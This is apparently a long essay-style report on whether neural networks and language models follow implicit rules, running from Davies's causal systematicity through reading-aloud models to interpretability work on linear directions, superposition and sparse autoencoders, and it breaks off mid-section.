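
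People who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other, and a natural explanation is that they have a *language of thought*, a system of mental symbols that combine as words do in a sentence. The same symbol for John could then occur in both thoughts. Causal systematicity seems to suggest a similar structure. If one component processes all the inputs about John and another all the inputs about Mary, an input about both needs one property that engages the first component and another that engages the second, so it begins to look like a two-word sentence.

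In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Davies used our everyday conception of thoughts, concepts and inference to argue for a language of thought. He took connectionism to be opposed to a language of thought, so he saw at least an apparent conflict between connectionism and our view of ourselves as thinkers.

In 1998 the philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to show that causally systematic inputs belong to a language of thought. In a coin sorter, for example, a coin's width counts as a syntactic property because all coins of the same value share it and it determines where they fall. But the width isn't a part of the coin, and it can't be moved from one coin to another as "John" can be moved from one sentence to another. To show that the inputs belong to a language, Davies would need to show that their shared properties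 behave like words. The objection doesn't affect the test for implicit rules, which requires only that something about the inputs engage the common cause.

Schröder also thought that Davies's argument that thought is causally systematic begs the question. Such an argument would certainly beg the question if it defined having a concept as having a single state that is a common cause of all the inferences involving that concept, because anyone who doubted that thought has such common causes would also doubt that people have concepts in this sense.

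### Networks and look-up tables

Schröder's other main objection is that the criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. Davies argued that networks with distributed representations are not causally systematic, and a table with a separate entry for each sentence isn't either. Schröder understandably found this grouping counterintuitive. Adjusting a network's weights for one sentence during training also affects how it handles other sentences, including some it wasn't trained on, whereas adding an entry to a look-up table doesn't change the others.

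A defender of Davies could reply that the two systems are alike only in failing a test for a particular rule, much as whales and bicycles are alike in not being fish. Schröder preferred to modify the notion of causal systematicity so that it no longer groups the two systems together. He linked his version to the idea that several dispositions can have the same *categorical base*, the underlying structure that gives a thing its dispositions. For example, the free electrons in copper make it a good conductor of both electricity and heat. Similarly, one set of weights in a network would underlie both the disposition to answer "Paris" for the tower and the disposition to answer "Berlin" for the gate, whereas in a table each disposition has its own entry.

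This captures a real difference between networks and tables, but it comes close to letting the whole network count as the common cause. A network could memorise a thousand unrelated sentences in one set of weights. Its dispositions to complete them would then have the same base, although it followed no rule about what they mean. A shared base is therefore not enough to show that a network follows a rule.

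Schröder also separated whether a single rule is causally effective from whether it is psychologically real, and thought that implicit rules might be real without being effective. Anyone who accepts this can ascribe more rules to networks. But a rule that is not causally effective does not explain how a network gets from a sentence to its answer, and it gives no reason to expect the answers it covers to change together.

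### Rules for reading aloud

Psychologists ran into these questions when they built models of how people read words aloud. English spelling has rules with exceptions. "Gave", "save" and "wave" rhyme, but "have" doesn't rhyme with them. According to the *dual-route* model, readers use two procedures. One retrieves the pronunciation of a known word from a mental dictionary, and the other assembles a pronunciation from rules that connect spellings with sounds. What the reader says depends on which finishes first. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland presented a three-layer network that had neither a dictionary nor rules. They claimed that a single procedure, learned from ordinary words, could replace both routes. In *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, Andrews uses Davies's 1990 paper to ask in what sense such a network might have rules after all.

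The clearest evidence that readers know the rules is that they can pronounce invented words such as "mave". A system that does this conforms to the rules, whatever happens inside it. The 1989 network did poorly even at this. Seidenberg and McClelland pointed out that its error scores distinguished between invented words that people read with different speed and accuracy. But Besner and colleagues found in 1990 that it was very bad at activating the right output units for such words. They suggested that it had, if anything, learned only the dictionary route.

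Seidenberg and McClelland blamed the limited training vocabulary and the way they had coded the letters. Andrews doubts that the vocabulary explains enough, because two later systems learned to read invented words from essentially the same vocabulary. Max Coltheart and colleagues built one, a program with explicit rules, and David Plaut and McClelland described the other, a revised network, in 1993.

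The coding looks more important. The 1989 network received words as overlapping groups of three characters. In a scheme of this kind, "make" consists of "\_ma", "mak", "ake" and "ke\_", where "\_" marks the edge of the word, and "ham" consists of "\_ha", "ham" and "am\_". Both words contain "m", but they share no group. As Andrews notes, the coding did not ensure that the same letter involved the same input units in different words. Words with a letter in common therefore did not necessarily share an input property.

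Plaut and McClelland instead gave their network a separate input unit for each letter or letter group in each position, and a separate output unit for each sound in each position. They also added connections within the later layers that let the network's activity settle into stable patterns, and they attributed most of the improvement to these patterns. Andrews replies that the new coding might account for all of it. The revision changed the coding and the connections at once, and nobody had yet systematically compared different codings in otherwise identical networks.

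A third family, the *multiple-level* models, has no stored rules but has built-in units for words and parts of words. All words that contain a given part activate the same unit. According to Andrews, no experiment had distinguished these models from models with explicit rules. The table applies the test to all the models, using the rule that words beginning with the letter "m" begin with the sound *m*.

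| Model | Shared input property | Common cause | Result for the "m" rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-route model | The letter "m", which the model identifies before it applies a rule | The stored rule for "m" | The rule is explicit, but the dictionary may supply known words without it |
| Multiple-level model | The letter "m" | The built-in unit for "m" | The model follows the rule implicitly |
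| 1989 network | The coding guarantees none | None known | Conformity at best |
| 1993 network | The input unit for "m" at the beginning | Perhaps the connections from that unit | It may follow the rule implicitly, especially for regular words |

The result for the dual-route model also depends on P. If P contains only invented words, the stored rule takes part in every transition. If P also contains "make" and "milk", the dictionary may be faster for these words, and then the rule doesn't produce their pronunciation, although it would have given the same one.

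The 1993 network is harder to judge. Its input unit for "m" takes part in the reading of every word that begins with "m" because of how the designers coded the words. To be a common cause, the unit must also contribute the same sound, *m*, each time. If its connections affected the whole pronunciation of each word in a different way, the words would share some connections without sharing a rule. Andrews reports that what the network learned appears to divide into the parts of words, particularly for regular words, which favours a common cause. Training may also have created common causes in the middle layer of the 1989 network, even though its coding didn't guarantee them.

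Patients with *surface dyslexia*, a reading disorder, provide evidence of the kind Evans looked for. They can still read according to the rules but have lost much of their knowledge of particular words, so they may pronounce "have" to rhyme with "gave". Coltheart and colleagues took this as decisive evidence against networks that do not store rules and words separately. For Andrews, whether it counts against them depends on what knowing the rules consists in. If it consists in coding words by the parts they share, a network with such a code is in the same position as a multiple-level model. It then matters whether the network is sensitive to how many different words contain a part, independently of how often each word occurs. "Have" is a very common word, but many more words ending in "-ave" rhyme with "gave". A network that had learned the rule would read the made-up word "mave" to rhyme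 with "gave", while one that responded mainly to the frequency of each word might rhyme it with "have".

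## Why distributed representations seem to fail the test

The 1993 reading network had a single input unit for "m" at the beginning of a word because its designers gave it one. Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could have anything comparable for meanings. In the 1990 paper that contains his definition, he argued that such networks fail the test:

1. In a distributed network, the pattern of activation for an item changes with the item's context.
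2. So inputs that are alike in meaning share no property that fixes how the network processes them.
3. So the transitions from these inputs to their outputs run through overlapping sets of weights, and not through one common cause.
4. So it is at best approximately correct to say that the network follows the rule.

Budding illustrates the argument with the phrases "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". A symbolic program would use the same symbol for coffee in both, but a network is likely to represent coffee slightly differently in each. No single pattern can therefore lead the network to treat all inputs about coffee alike, so different inputs may set off different processes even if the outputs are all correct.

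### Coffee without the cup

The claim about changing patterns comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he contrasts the concepts that people use to describe the world, such as coffee and cup, with the much finer features that a network's units encode. He calls this move from concepts to features a "dimension shift". After the shift, coffee is a pattern over many units rather than a single item that the network can fetch or pass on. A step that a symbolic program takes all at once, such as fetching an item from memory, often becomes many small numerical operations.

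One might still hope to find the network's pattern for coffee by subtraction:

coffee = (cup with coffee) − (empty cup)

But what remains depends on the cup. It might include a feature for brown liquid touching china, which would be missing if one subtracted an empty jar from a jar of ground coffee. Smolensky calls the relation among the resulting patterns "a family resemblance", the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for things, such as games, that resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing any one feature.

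The coffee patterns may still share a property that could determine how the network processes them. For example, suppose three units code whether something is liquid, whether it looks brown and whether it has a strong smell.

| Situation | Liquid | Brown | Smell | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee in a sealed glass flask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ground coffee in an open jar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
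| Coffee in a paper cup with a lid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A glass of water | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A wooden table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No unit is active in all three coffee situations. But a unit in the next layer could add up the three activations and become active only if the sum exceeds 1.5. It would then respond to all three coffee patterns but not to the water or the table. A sum above 1.5 is a physical property that the coffee patterns share, and it causes the next unit to become active. The patterns can therefore vary with context and still share a property, as long as that property can be a value along a direction and doesn't have to be an identical part of each pattern.

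Davies's argument depends mostly on this step from varying patterns to the lack of a shared property, and the step isn't valid as it stands. Still, the example shows why he might insist on it. Hot chocolate is liquid, brown and fragrant, so its sum is 3, and the unit would respond to it too. The patterns share a resemblance to typical coffee, but that resemblance matches the concept of coffee only roughly.

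### Two networks that differ by one proposition

A shared property at the input would help little if the weights then mixed everything together. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued along these lines using two small networks in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, published in the same year as Davies's paper.

Their Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output unit. They trained it to judge sixteen propositions, ten true and six false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". The first eight input units coded the animal and the other eight coded the feature attributed to it. Training stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for true propositions and below 0.1 for false ones. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual in such networks, Network A has 68 weights.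 It also has five biases, which are fixed numbers that the hidden and output units add to their weighted sums.

Network B had the same layout and was trained on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, one could point to the part that stored the new proposition. But the differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", and Ramsey and colleagues could not match them to the addition. In both networks, each weight helped to encode many propositions, and the information about any one proposition was scattered throughout the network.

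Ramsey and colleagues targeted the ordinary idea of a belief. We find it natural to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten that the car keys were in the refrigerator, and had forgotten nothing else. We also assume that a person can use one belief in a piece of reasoning without using another. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau has long believed that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. If he infers that the butler is lying, he may have relied on the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both, and we ordinarily assume there is a fact about which he relied on. Network A has no separate part for each belief, so there seems to be no such fact about it. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like this,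 there are no beliefs of the kind we ordinarily describe. They take no position on whether it does.

The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because two training runs that start from different random weights can end with very different weights even if the training examples are identical. Unless both networks started from the same weights, some of the widespread differences between them may be unrelated to fish eggs.

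More importantly for implicit rules, a system can lack a separate state for each proposition and still have common causes. Evans's speaker who uses T2 has no state for "Fa" alone, because she also uses her states for "a" and "F" to understand other sentences. By the standard of Ramsey and colleagues, her understanding of "Fa" would not be a separate item, yet she is Evans's model case of following implicit rules.

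Network A does not fit the first step of Davies's argument either, because its input codes do not vary with context. The table gives a few of these codes.

| Proposition | Code for the animal | Code for the feature | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | False |
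| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | True |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

The code for dogs is the same in every proposition about dogs, and its last two units are active for no other animal. This is the kind of shared input property that Davies requires. If the network still has no common causes, the reason must be how training set the weights.

The codes contain a pattern that could provide a common cause. For dogs and cats, the feature code has at least four active units in every true proposition and only two in every false one. For fish, it has two or three active units in the true propositions and at least four in the false ones. A network could get all seventeen answers right by separating fish from the other animals and registering roughly how many feature units are active. Ramsey and colleagues report that Network A also correctly accepted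 "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", both of which were new to it. This shortcut would give the same two answers, since the code for legs has four active units and the code for scales has two. The answers alone can't show whether Network A worked this way, but if it did, it followed a simple rule about active units and stored no propositions about animals.

### Looking for beliefs in the activations

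Several people told Ramsey and colleagues that the separate items might be present but hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, and somebody who inspected the addresses would struggle to find the sentence. A user could still erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely.

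Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, proposed that a network's beliefs could be found in the activation patterns of its hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units have activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently percentages). These numbers define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a point can't be a belief because it doesn't last. You have presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time and loses it when the next input arrives.

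That is a fair objection to identifying patterns with beliefs, but it doesn't count against patterns as common causes, which don't have to exist between inputs. The proposal's weakness here is that we would also expect a network that had memorised the propositions to have a separate point for each one. Evidence for a rule would have to show that the points for different inputs have something in common, such as a shared position along one direction.

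Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that a lasting belief might be the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. Dispositions do last, but Ramsey and colleagues objected that Network A's dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't say that the disposition for one proposition was at work in a given episode while another was not.

The philosopher Andy Clark thought one could say which belief caused an action without finding a separate part for each belief. As Stich explains in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Somebody who sees a car crash and calls the emergency services would not have called if she had not believed there had been a crash, but she would have called even if she had not believed that cats have fur. Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose the belief about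 the train led Clouseau to conclude that the butler was lying. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. If so, Clark's criterion wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause.

Researchers who experiment on networks can run into the same problem. If they disable one process and a second one takes over, the answer stays the same, and they may wrongly conclude that the first process played no part in producing it. Clark's approach is still useful, but an unchanged output is weaker evidence than a changed one unless the researchers have also checked for a backup process.

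### Structure in a trained network

In 1995 Istvan Berkeley and four colleagues published an analysis of a network that had learned to classify logical inferences. Berkeley's *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* uses this network to ask what Smolensky's finer features are in practice. The network had fourteen input units, ten hidden units and three output units. It had to identify the type of each of 576 simple inferences and report whether the inference was valid.

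After training, the researchers fixed the weights, presented all 576 inferences again and recorded every hidden unit's activation for each one. They plotted each unit's activations along a line. The activations often fell into bands with gaps between them, and the researchers checked what the inputs that produced each band had in common.

The eighth hidden unit was easy to interpret. Its activations formed three bands of 192 inferences each, with means of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82. All the inferences in the lowest band contained "or", all those in the middle band "if ... then", and all those in the highest band "not both ... and". Other units were harder to interpret. For the third one, 456 of the 576 inferences fell into a band near zero and shared no particular feature, while its other bands depended on complicated relations between the parts of an inference. But most bands in the network could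 be interpreted.

The most relevant finding concerns *modus ponens*, the form of inference "If A then B; A; therefore B". Every valid inference of this form put the ten hidden units into the same combination of bands. The input properties that went with this combination were almost the same as the conditions in the textbook rule. The only one missing was that the conclusion must match the second part of the "if" sentence in being negated or not, so that "therefore not B" can't replace "therefore B". It was missing because the network's limited set of training problems never made the difference matter.

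So although nobody had programmed the network with rules, it had an internal state shared by all the cases of one rule, and the analysis showed where its version differed from the textbook's. This is much better evidence of a common cause than the outputs could provide. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers recorded activations without changing them, and the eighth unit might register the connective without contributing much to the answer. The method also needs *value units*, which respond most strongly when their weighted sum is near a particular value. The units in most networks of the time became steadily more active as the sum rose, so bands may be harder to find in those networks.

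This network also didn't have to handle context-dependent patterns like those in Smolensky's coffee example, because two of its input units coded the connective in the same way in every problem. The analysis is therefore evidence against inferring the lack of a common cause from overlapping weights, but not against the claim that varying patterns share no property. Berkeley goes further and sees a case for calling such networks symbolic systems, but this depends on counting anything that stands for something as a symbol. The states of his network's hidden units don't qualify under a stricter definition that also requires symbols to combine with one another, though a network can follow an implicit rule without symbols of that kind.

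### Identity or similarity

Given these results, whether a distributed network has common causes is an empirical question, but we still have to decide how alike the inputs must be. Davies requires them to share an identical property, whereas the patterns in Smolensky's networks are only similar to one another.

The best reason to require identical representations, rather than similar ones, is that identity guarantees that the same process will respond to a representation in any context. In the classical systems that Fodor and Pylyshyn defend, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs, so a process that responds to it will also do so in new sentences. Similarity doesn't guarantee this, because an unusual context may change the pattern so much that the usual process doesn't start. Accepting similarity could also make the test too easy. Any two patterns are similar in some respect,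 so without a limit on what counts as similar, almost every network that conforms to a rule could pass as approximately following it.

Smolensky accepted that symbolic rules approximately describe what a network does, but his view doesn't support ascribing implicit rules to it. He compared traditional models of the mind to classical mechanics and neural networks to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate and covers more cases. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) calls this the "Newtonian" account. According to it, a theory with symbolic rules describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but the network doesn't behave as it does because it knows those rules, even tacitly. The network's outputs show what this report calls approximate conformity to the rules, but only its own numerical laws explain those outputs.

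Ramsey and colleagues thought even this comparison was too favourable to common sense. They compared beliefs instead to caloric, the nonexistent fluid that scientists once thought heat consisted of. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* objects to this sort of inference because quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday picture of tables and chairs either, yet nobody concludes that tables and chairs don't exist. Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, adds that a good higher-level description may group together mechanisms that differ physically. That may be enough to defend the existence of beliefs, but it doesn't show that a network follows an implicit rule, since one could group a list of memorised sentences in the same way.

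An implicit rule has to allow for approximation in the causes, and even Davies's coin sorter has some. Real coins wear down, and no two have exactly the same width. The sorter works because each hole accepts a range of widths, and all the coins in that range take the same path. Digital computers likewise treat a range of voltages as a 1. If the physical pattern had to be identical each time, these systems would fail the test along with the networks, so that requirement is too strict. Budding reaches the same conclusion about language models. It is more reasonable to require that the varying inputs all engage the same cause.

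One can then check how far a network meets this requirement. Suppose that 97 of 100 sentences about coffee engage one internal state and the network gets the other three right in some other way. The claim that the network follows the rule would then be approximately correct, though not for Smolensky's reason. It would be approximate because three sentences bypass the common cause, even though all 100 outputs fit the rule exactly.

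## Finding a shared input property in a language model

Budding thinks that Davies's objection fails for language models because their embedding layer gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings. Budding therefore proposes that inputs with similar meanings don't need to share an identical property, as long as the model places them near one another in its vector space and so processes them through the same cause. "Drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" can then count as alike.

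The vectors are similar because words that people use in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and a model predicts the next word better if it handles such words alike. But "coffee" and "tea" also occur in similar contexts, and so do the names of famous landmarks. A rule about the Eiffel Tower must not apply to the Brandenburg Gate, however close their vectors are, and Budding doesn't say how close two vectors must be for the same rule to apply to both.

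### Where in the model to look

Budding describes a word's embedding as carrying information about its context. That is true of the vectors in later layers, after attention has added information from the surrounding text, but a token's entry in the embedding table is the same in every sentence. (Some models add a vector for the token's position, which doesn't depend on the other words either.) At the embedding layer, the two phrases about coffee contain the same vector for "coffee", so the model meets even Davies's strict condition.

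This does not help with inputs that express the same thing in different words. "Gustave Eiffel's iron landmark stands in" doesn't name the tower, and nothing in the embedding table marks it as being about the tower. Conversely, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The height of the Eiffel Tower is" contain the same name but have different answers. A model can sort such prompts by meaning only after several layers have combined their words.

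The last layer, on the other hand, is too late to look for a shared property. The output layer computes a token's probability from the *product* of the final vector and the token's own vector, which it gets by multiplying the two unit by unit and adding up the results. The final vectors of all prompts that lead to "Paris" must therefore have a high product with the vector for "Paris", even if the model has memorised every sentence separately.

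The condition should therefore apply to the vectors that enter the suspected common cause. If researchers suspect a feed-forward layer in the middle of the model, the vectors for prompts about the tower's location have to share a property when they enter that layer. Earlier layers may process the prompts differently, just as a coin sorter could have several slots that lead to the same slope.

### Near inputs on different paths

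Budding grants that it is hard to confirm that near inputs take the same path. Her evidence is indirect. When researchers change a fact in a model, its answers to paraphrases change too. This suggests that the answers have a common cause, but it doesn't show that nearness triggers that cause. In her November 2025 dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding still calls the evidence preliminary.

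In a nonlinear network, a small difference between inputs can have a large effect. A unit that becomes active when a sum exceeds 1.5 is inactive at 1.4 but equally active at 1.6 and 3.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for such effects in three models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the model's vectors for each day of the week over sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." The seven averages lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. The researchers drew a smooth closed curve through them, moved a day's vector along it in equal steps at an early layer, and recorded what changed in a late layer and in the predicted next token. A step made little difference near any of the days but a large difference between two days.

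This partly supports Budding, since each day has a region around it in which small differences hardly matter, like the range of widths that one hole in the coin sorter accepts. But the relevant property is which region a vector is in, and two vectors on opposite sides of a boundary may be closer together than two in the same region. Some of the effect came from the model's predictions of the weekday names, though a weaker effect remained when the researchers excluded those predictions. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate the regions that real inputs occupy.

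Ordinary text creates another problem for nearness. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each sixteen tokens long and ending in a day of the week. In the plane that shows the circle best, vectors for the same day typically scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. The vector for "Monday" in one text can therefore easily lie closer to the average for Tuesday than to the average for Monday.

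The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting vectors, which reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven vectors in the same way. A day is therefore identified mainly by where its vector lies relative to those of the other days in the same context. A later layer that used absolute position in this plane without correcting for the shift would sometimes confuse the days.

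### A direction that later layers read

A shared direction is a better candidate than nearness for the property that Davies requires. The table illustrates this with the three units for liquid, brown colour and strong smell. It compares the coffee patterns with two others, first by their distance from coffee in a flask and then by their product with the direction (1, 1, 1).

| Situation | Pattern | Distance from coffee in a flask | Product with (1, 1, 1) |
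| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee in a sealed glass flask | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Ground coffee in an open jar | (0, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Coffee in a paper cup with a lid | (1, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| A glass of water | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A wooden table | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Coffee in a flask is closer to a glass of water or a wooden table than to the other coffees, but the product groups the three coffees together.

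The shared product affects what the network does only if the next layer's weights make that layer respond to it. The unit that adds up all three activations responds to it because its weights are (1, 1, 1). A unit with weights (1, −1, 0) receives 0 from the flask, −1 from the jar and 1 from the paper cup. If every unit in the next layer had those weights, the coffee patterns would still have the same product with (1, 1, 1), but that product would not affect what the network does.

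Another drawback of distances is that they can change even when the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose someone multiplies the smell unit's activations by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten. The network still gives the same outputs, but the distance between coffee in the flask and ground coffee rises from 1.41 to about 10. The unit that responds to coffee now has weights (1, 1, 0.1) and still receives an input of 2 from each of the three coffee patterns.

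Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a model's representations should still hold after any change that leaves the model's function intact. They show that such changes can be made inside a transformer's attention layers, at the point where the model compares tokens, so distances and angles measured there don't describe the model's function.

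The direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction used to change it. In the rescaled coffee network, (1, 1, 0.1) is used to read how coffee-like a pattern is, but a step that used to add (1, 1, 1) to the pattern now has to add (1, 1, 10). The two directions matched only because of the original scale. Researchers who find a direction for reading a feature therefore can't assume that moving activations along it will change only that feature.

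### Evidence for linear directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the view that neural networks code concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its appeal to a 2013 finding about word vectors. The vectors for "king" and "queen" differed in roughly the same way as those for "man" and "woman", so adding one fixed vector could turn a male word into its female counterpart. This method did not work for all analogies. One widely used set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

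Park and colleagues made the hypothesis precise for concepts that come in pairs, such as male and female. Lee and colleagues explain that it involves three claims: the differences between paired words share a direction, a simple weighted sum can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that the three claims fit together if one measures angles with what they call the causal inner product.

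At the output layer, one can see from the arithmetic why a shared direction would matter. Let x be the model's final vector for a text, and let u(queen) and u(king) be the vectors that the output layer uses for the two words. Then

ln [P(queen) / P(king)] = x · (u(queen) − u(king))

Moving the text's vector x along the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" makes "queen" more likely relative to "king". If "woman" and "man" differ by about the same vector, the same move also makes "woman" more likely relative to "man". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states that, in general, moving the text's vector along a concept's direction must raise the probability of that concept. Park and colleagues also require the move to leave unrelated concepts unchanged. In Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, they found directions for gender, for translation from English to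 French and for the step from a country to its capital, but none for the relation between a part and its whole.

Their proof covers only the last layer, where any two prompts with the same answer have something in common anyway. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also covers only the last layer. It uses a simplified mathematical model of language to argue that learning to predict the next token produces linear directions. The middle layers matter more for implicit rules. Experiments tend to find the clearest directions there, and Lee and colleagues say nobody yet knows why.

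Whether researchers find a direction can depend on how they describe the feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, researchers first used a weighted sum of activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone, and it was right only 62–75% of the time. When they instead predicted whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth of seven layers. A search may therefore fail because the researchers specified the wrong rule.

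Models may not represent some facts as directions. Researchers could calculate the vector for a capital from the vector for its country with one linear formula, but they could not do the same for a company and its chief executive, although the models had learned both relations well. A model can thus answer a family of questions correctly without this particular kind of shared property. Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that such linear formulas tend to work when the two names often occur together in the training text.

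Lee and colleagues conclude that one has to assess the hypothesis for a specific model, layer, feature and set of inputs, rather than in general. One also has to say whether the claim is that the direction is present or that the model uses it. Davies's condition requires both. A probe (a simple predictor trained on the activations) can show that a direction is present, but only changing the activations can show that later layers use it.

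### Features that need more than one direction

Some concepts need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for identifying them. A feature is several simpler features if it splits into parts that vary independently, such as the latitude and longitude of places, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A feature that doesn't split in either way needs more than one dimension.

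The main example is the circle of weekdays. If the radius is 1 and the days are evenly spaced, Monday has a value of 1 along the direction that points to it, but Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of 0.62, so this direction doesn't distinguish the day after Monday from the day before. A tilted direction could give all seven days different values, but going forward a day would raise the value for some days and lower it for others. On the circle, going forward a day is always the same turn of about 51 degrees.

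Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. With months instead of days, Mistral solved 125 of 144 and Llama solved 143. The researchers then changed the position on the circle to that of another day or month and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day or month almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector did. The later layers can therefore get the day or month from the circle alone, but because the researchers had averaged out the rest of the vector, the result doesn't show that they normally do.

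GPT-2 also represents the weekdays in a circle, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it. Gupta and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a model arranged cyclic concepts in a circle but did not use the circle to calculate.

Researchers can easily mistake the presence of information for its use, as a disagreement over how a model represents the time of day shows. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moves a day's vector towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were small. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did.

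They then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the vector equally far in the direction of the difference between late and early times changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The position on the circle varies with the time of day, but the model doesn't use that variation to predict the hour.

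### More features than units

A language model has to represent far more features than it has units in a layer. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, it represents them as directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

For example, the activations of two units can be plotted in a plane, where only two directions can be at right angles but three can be 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only A is present, with a strength of 1, a unit that reads A receives 1, while the units that read B and C receive −0.5, which the function *f* can turn into zero. Three features can therefore share two units without error when only one is present. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the units for A and B each receive only 0.5. So superposition works well as long as few features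 are present at once. With thousands of units, there is room for a great many directions that barely interfere.

The interference makes common causes overlap. Suppose that A leads to the answers about the Eiffel Tower and B to those about the Brandenburg Gate. Removing A by subtracting (1, 0) also raises the reading of B by 0.5. If the dot product of the two directions were −0.02, the reading would rise by only 0.02, but even that might change the answer in a close case.

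*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) notes that such interference could make a model's representations harder to decompose. Budding also gives superposition as a reason for caution about her own evidence. Even with superposition, A is still one common cause for all the tower prompts, but changing it may also affect other answers.

### Sparse autoencoders

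Nobody can list a model's features in advance, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to look for them. It learns a long dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each of the model's activation vectors from just a few of them. For a vector x, it calculates a list of strengths z, most of them zero, and adds up the dictionary's directions in those proportions to get a copy of x. Training minimises

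(squared distance between x and its copy) + λ × (number of non-zero strengths)

where λ sets how heavily the number of directions counts. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature.

Some of these candidates are easy to interpret. Lee and colleagues mention one in the small model Pythia-70M that responds to words beginning with "w". The best known is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When they increased the feature's strength, the model began bringing up the bridge in its answers. They also found features for security flaws in code, gender bias and deception.

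If one direction is active whenever a text is about the bridge, however the text is worded, then a network with distributed representations has the kind of shared property that Davies thought it would lack. Increasing the direction's strength shows that later layers respond to it. This does not show whether the model's ordinary answers about where the bridge is all depend on that direction.

Treating the dictionary as a list of the model's real features faces several objections. Yao and colleagues point out that different dictionaries can rebuild the same vectors. The preference for few non-zero strengths narrows the choice but generally leaves more than one dictionary. The result also depends on how one measures the distance between x and its copy, and therefore on scale.

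Engels and colleagues add that an autoencoder tends to split a circle into many separate directions. They found the circle of weekdays only by grouping dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, and they question whether single entries are the right units for explaining what a model does. If a rule about weekdays works through the circle, someone testing one entry at a time might miss the common cause.

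### The same direction in a different conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, give reasons to doubt that a feature means the same thing throughout a text, which researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually assume. They studied how language models represent truth. Earlier work on this seemed encouraging. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites a study by Marks and Tegmark in which one direction separated true from false statements on many topics.

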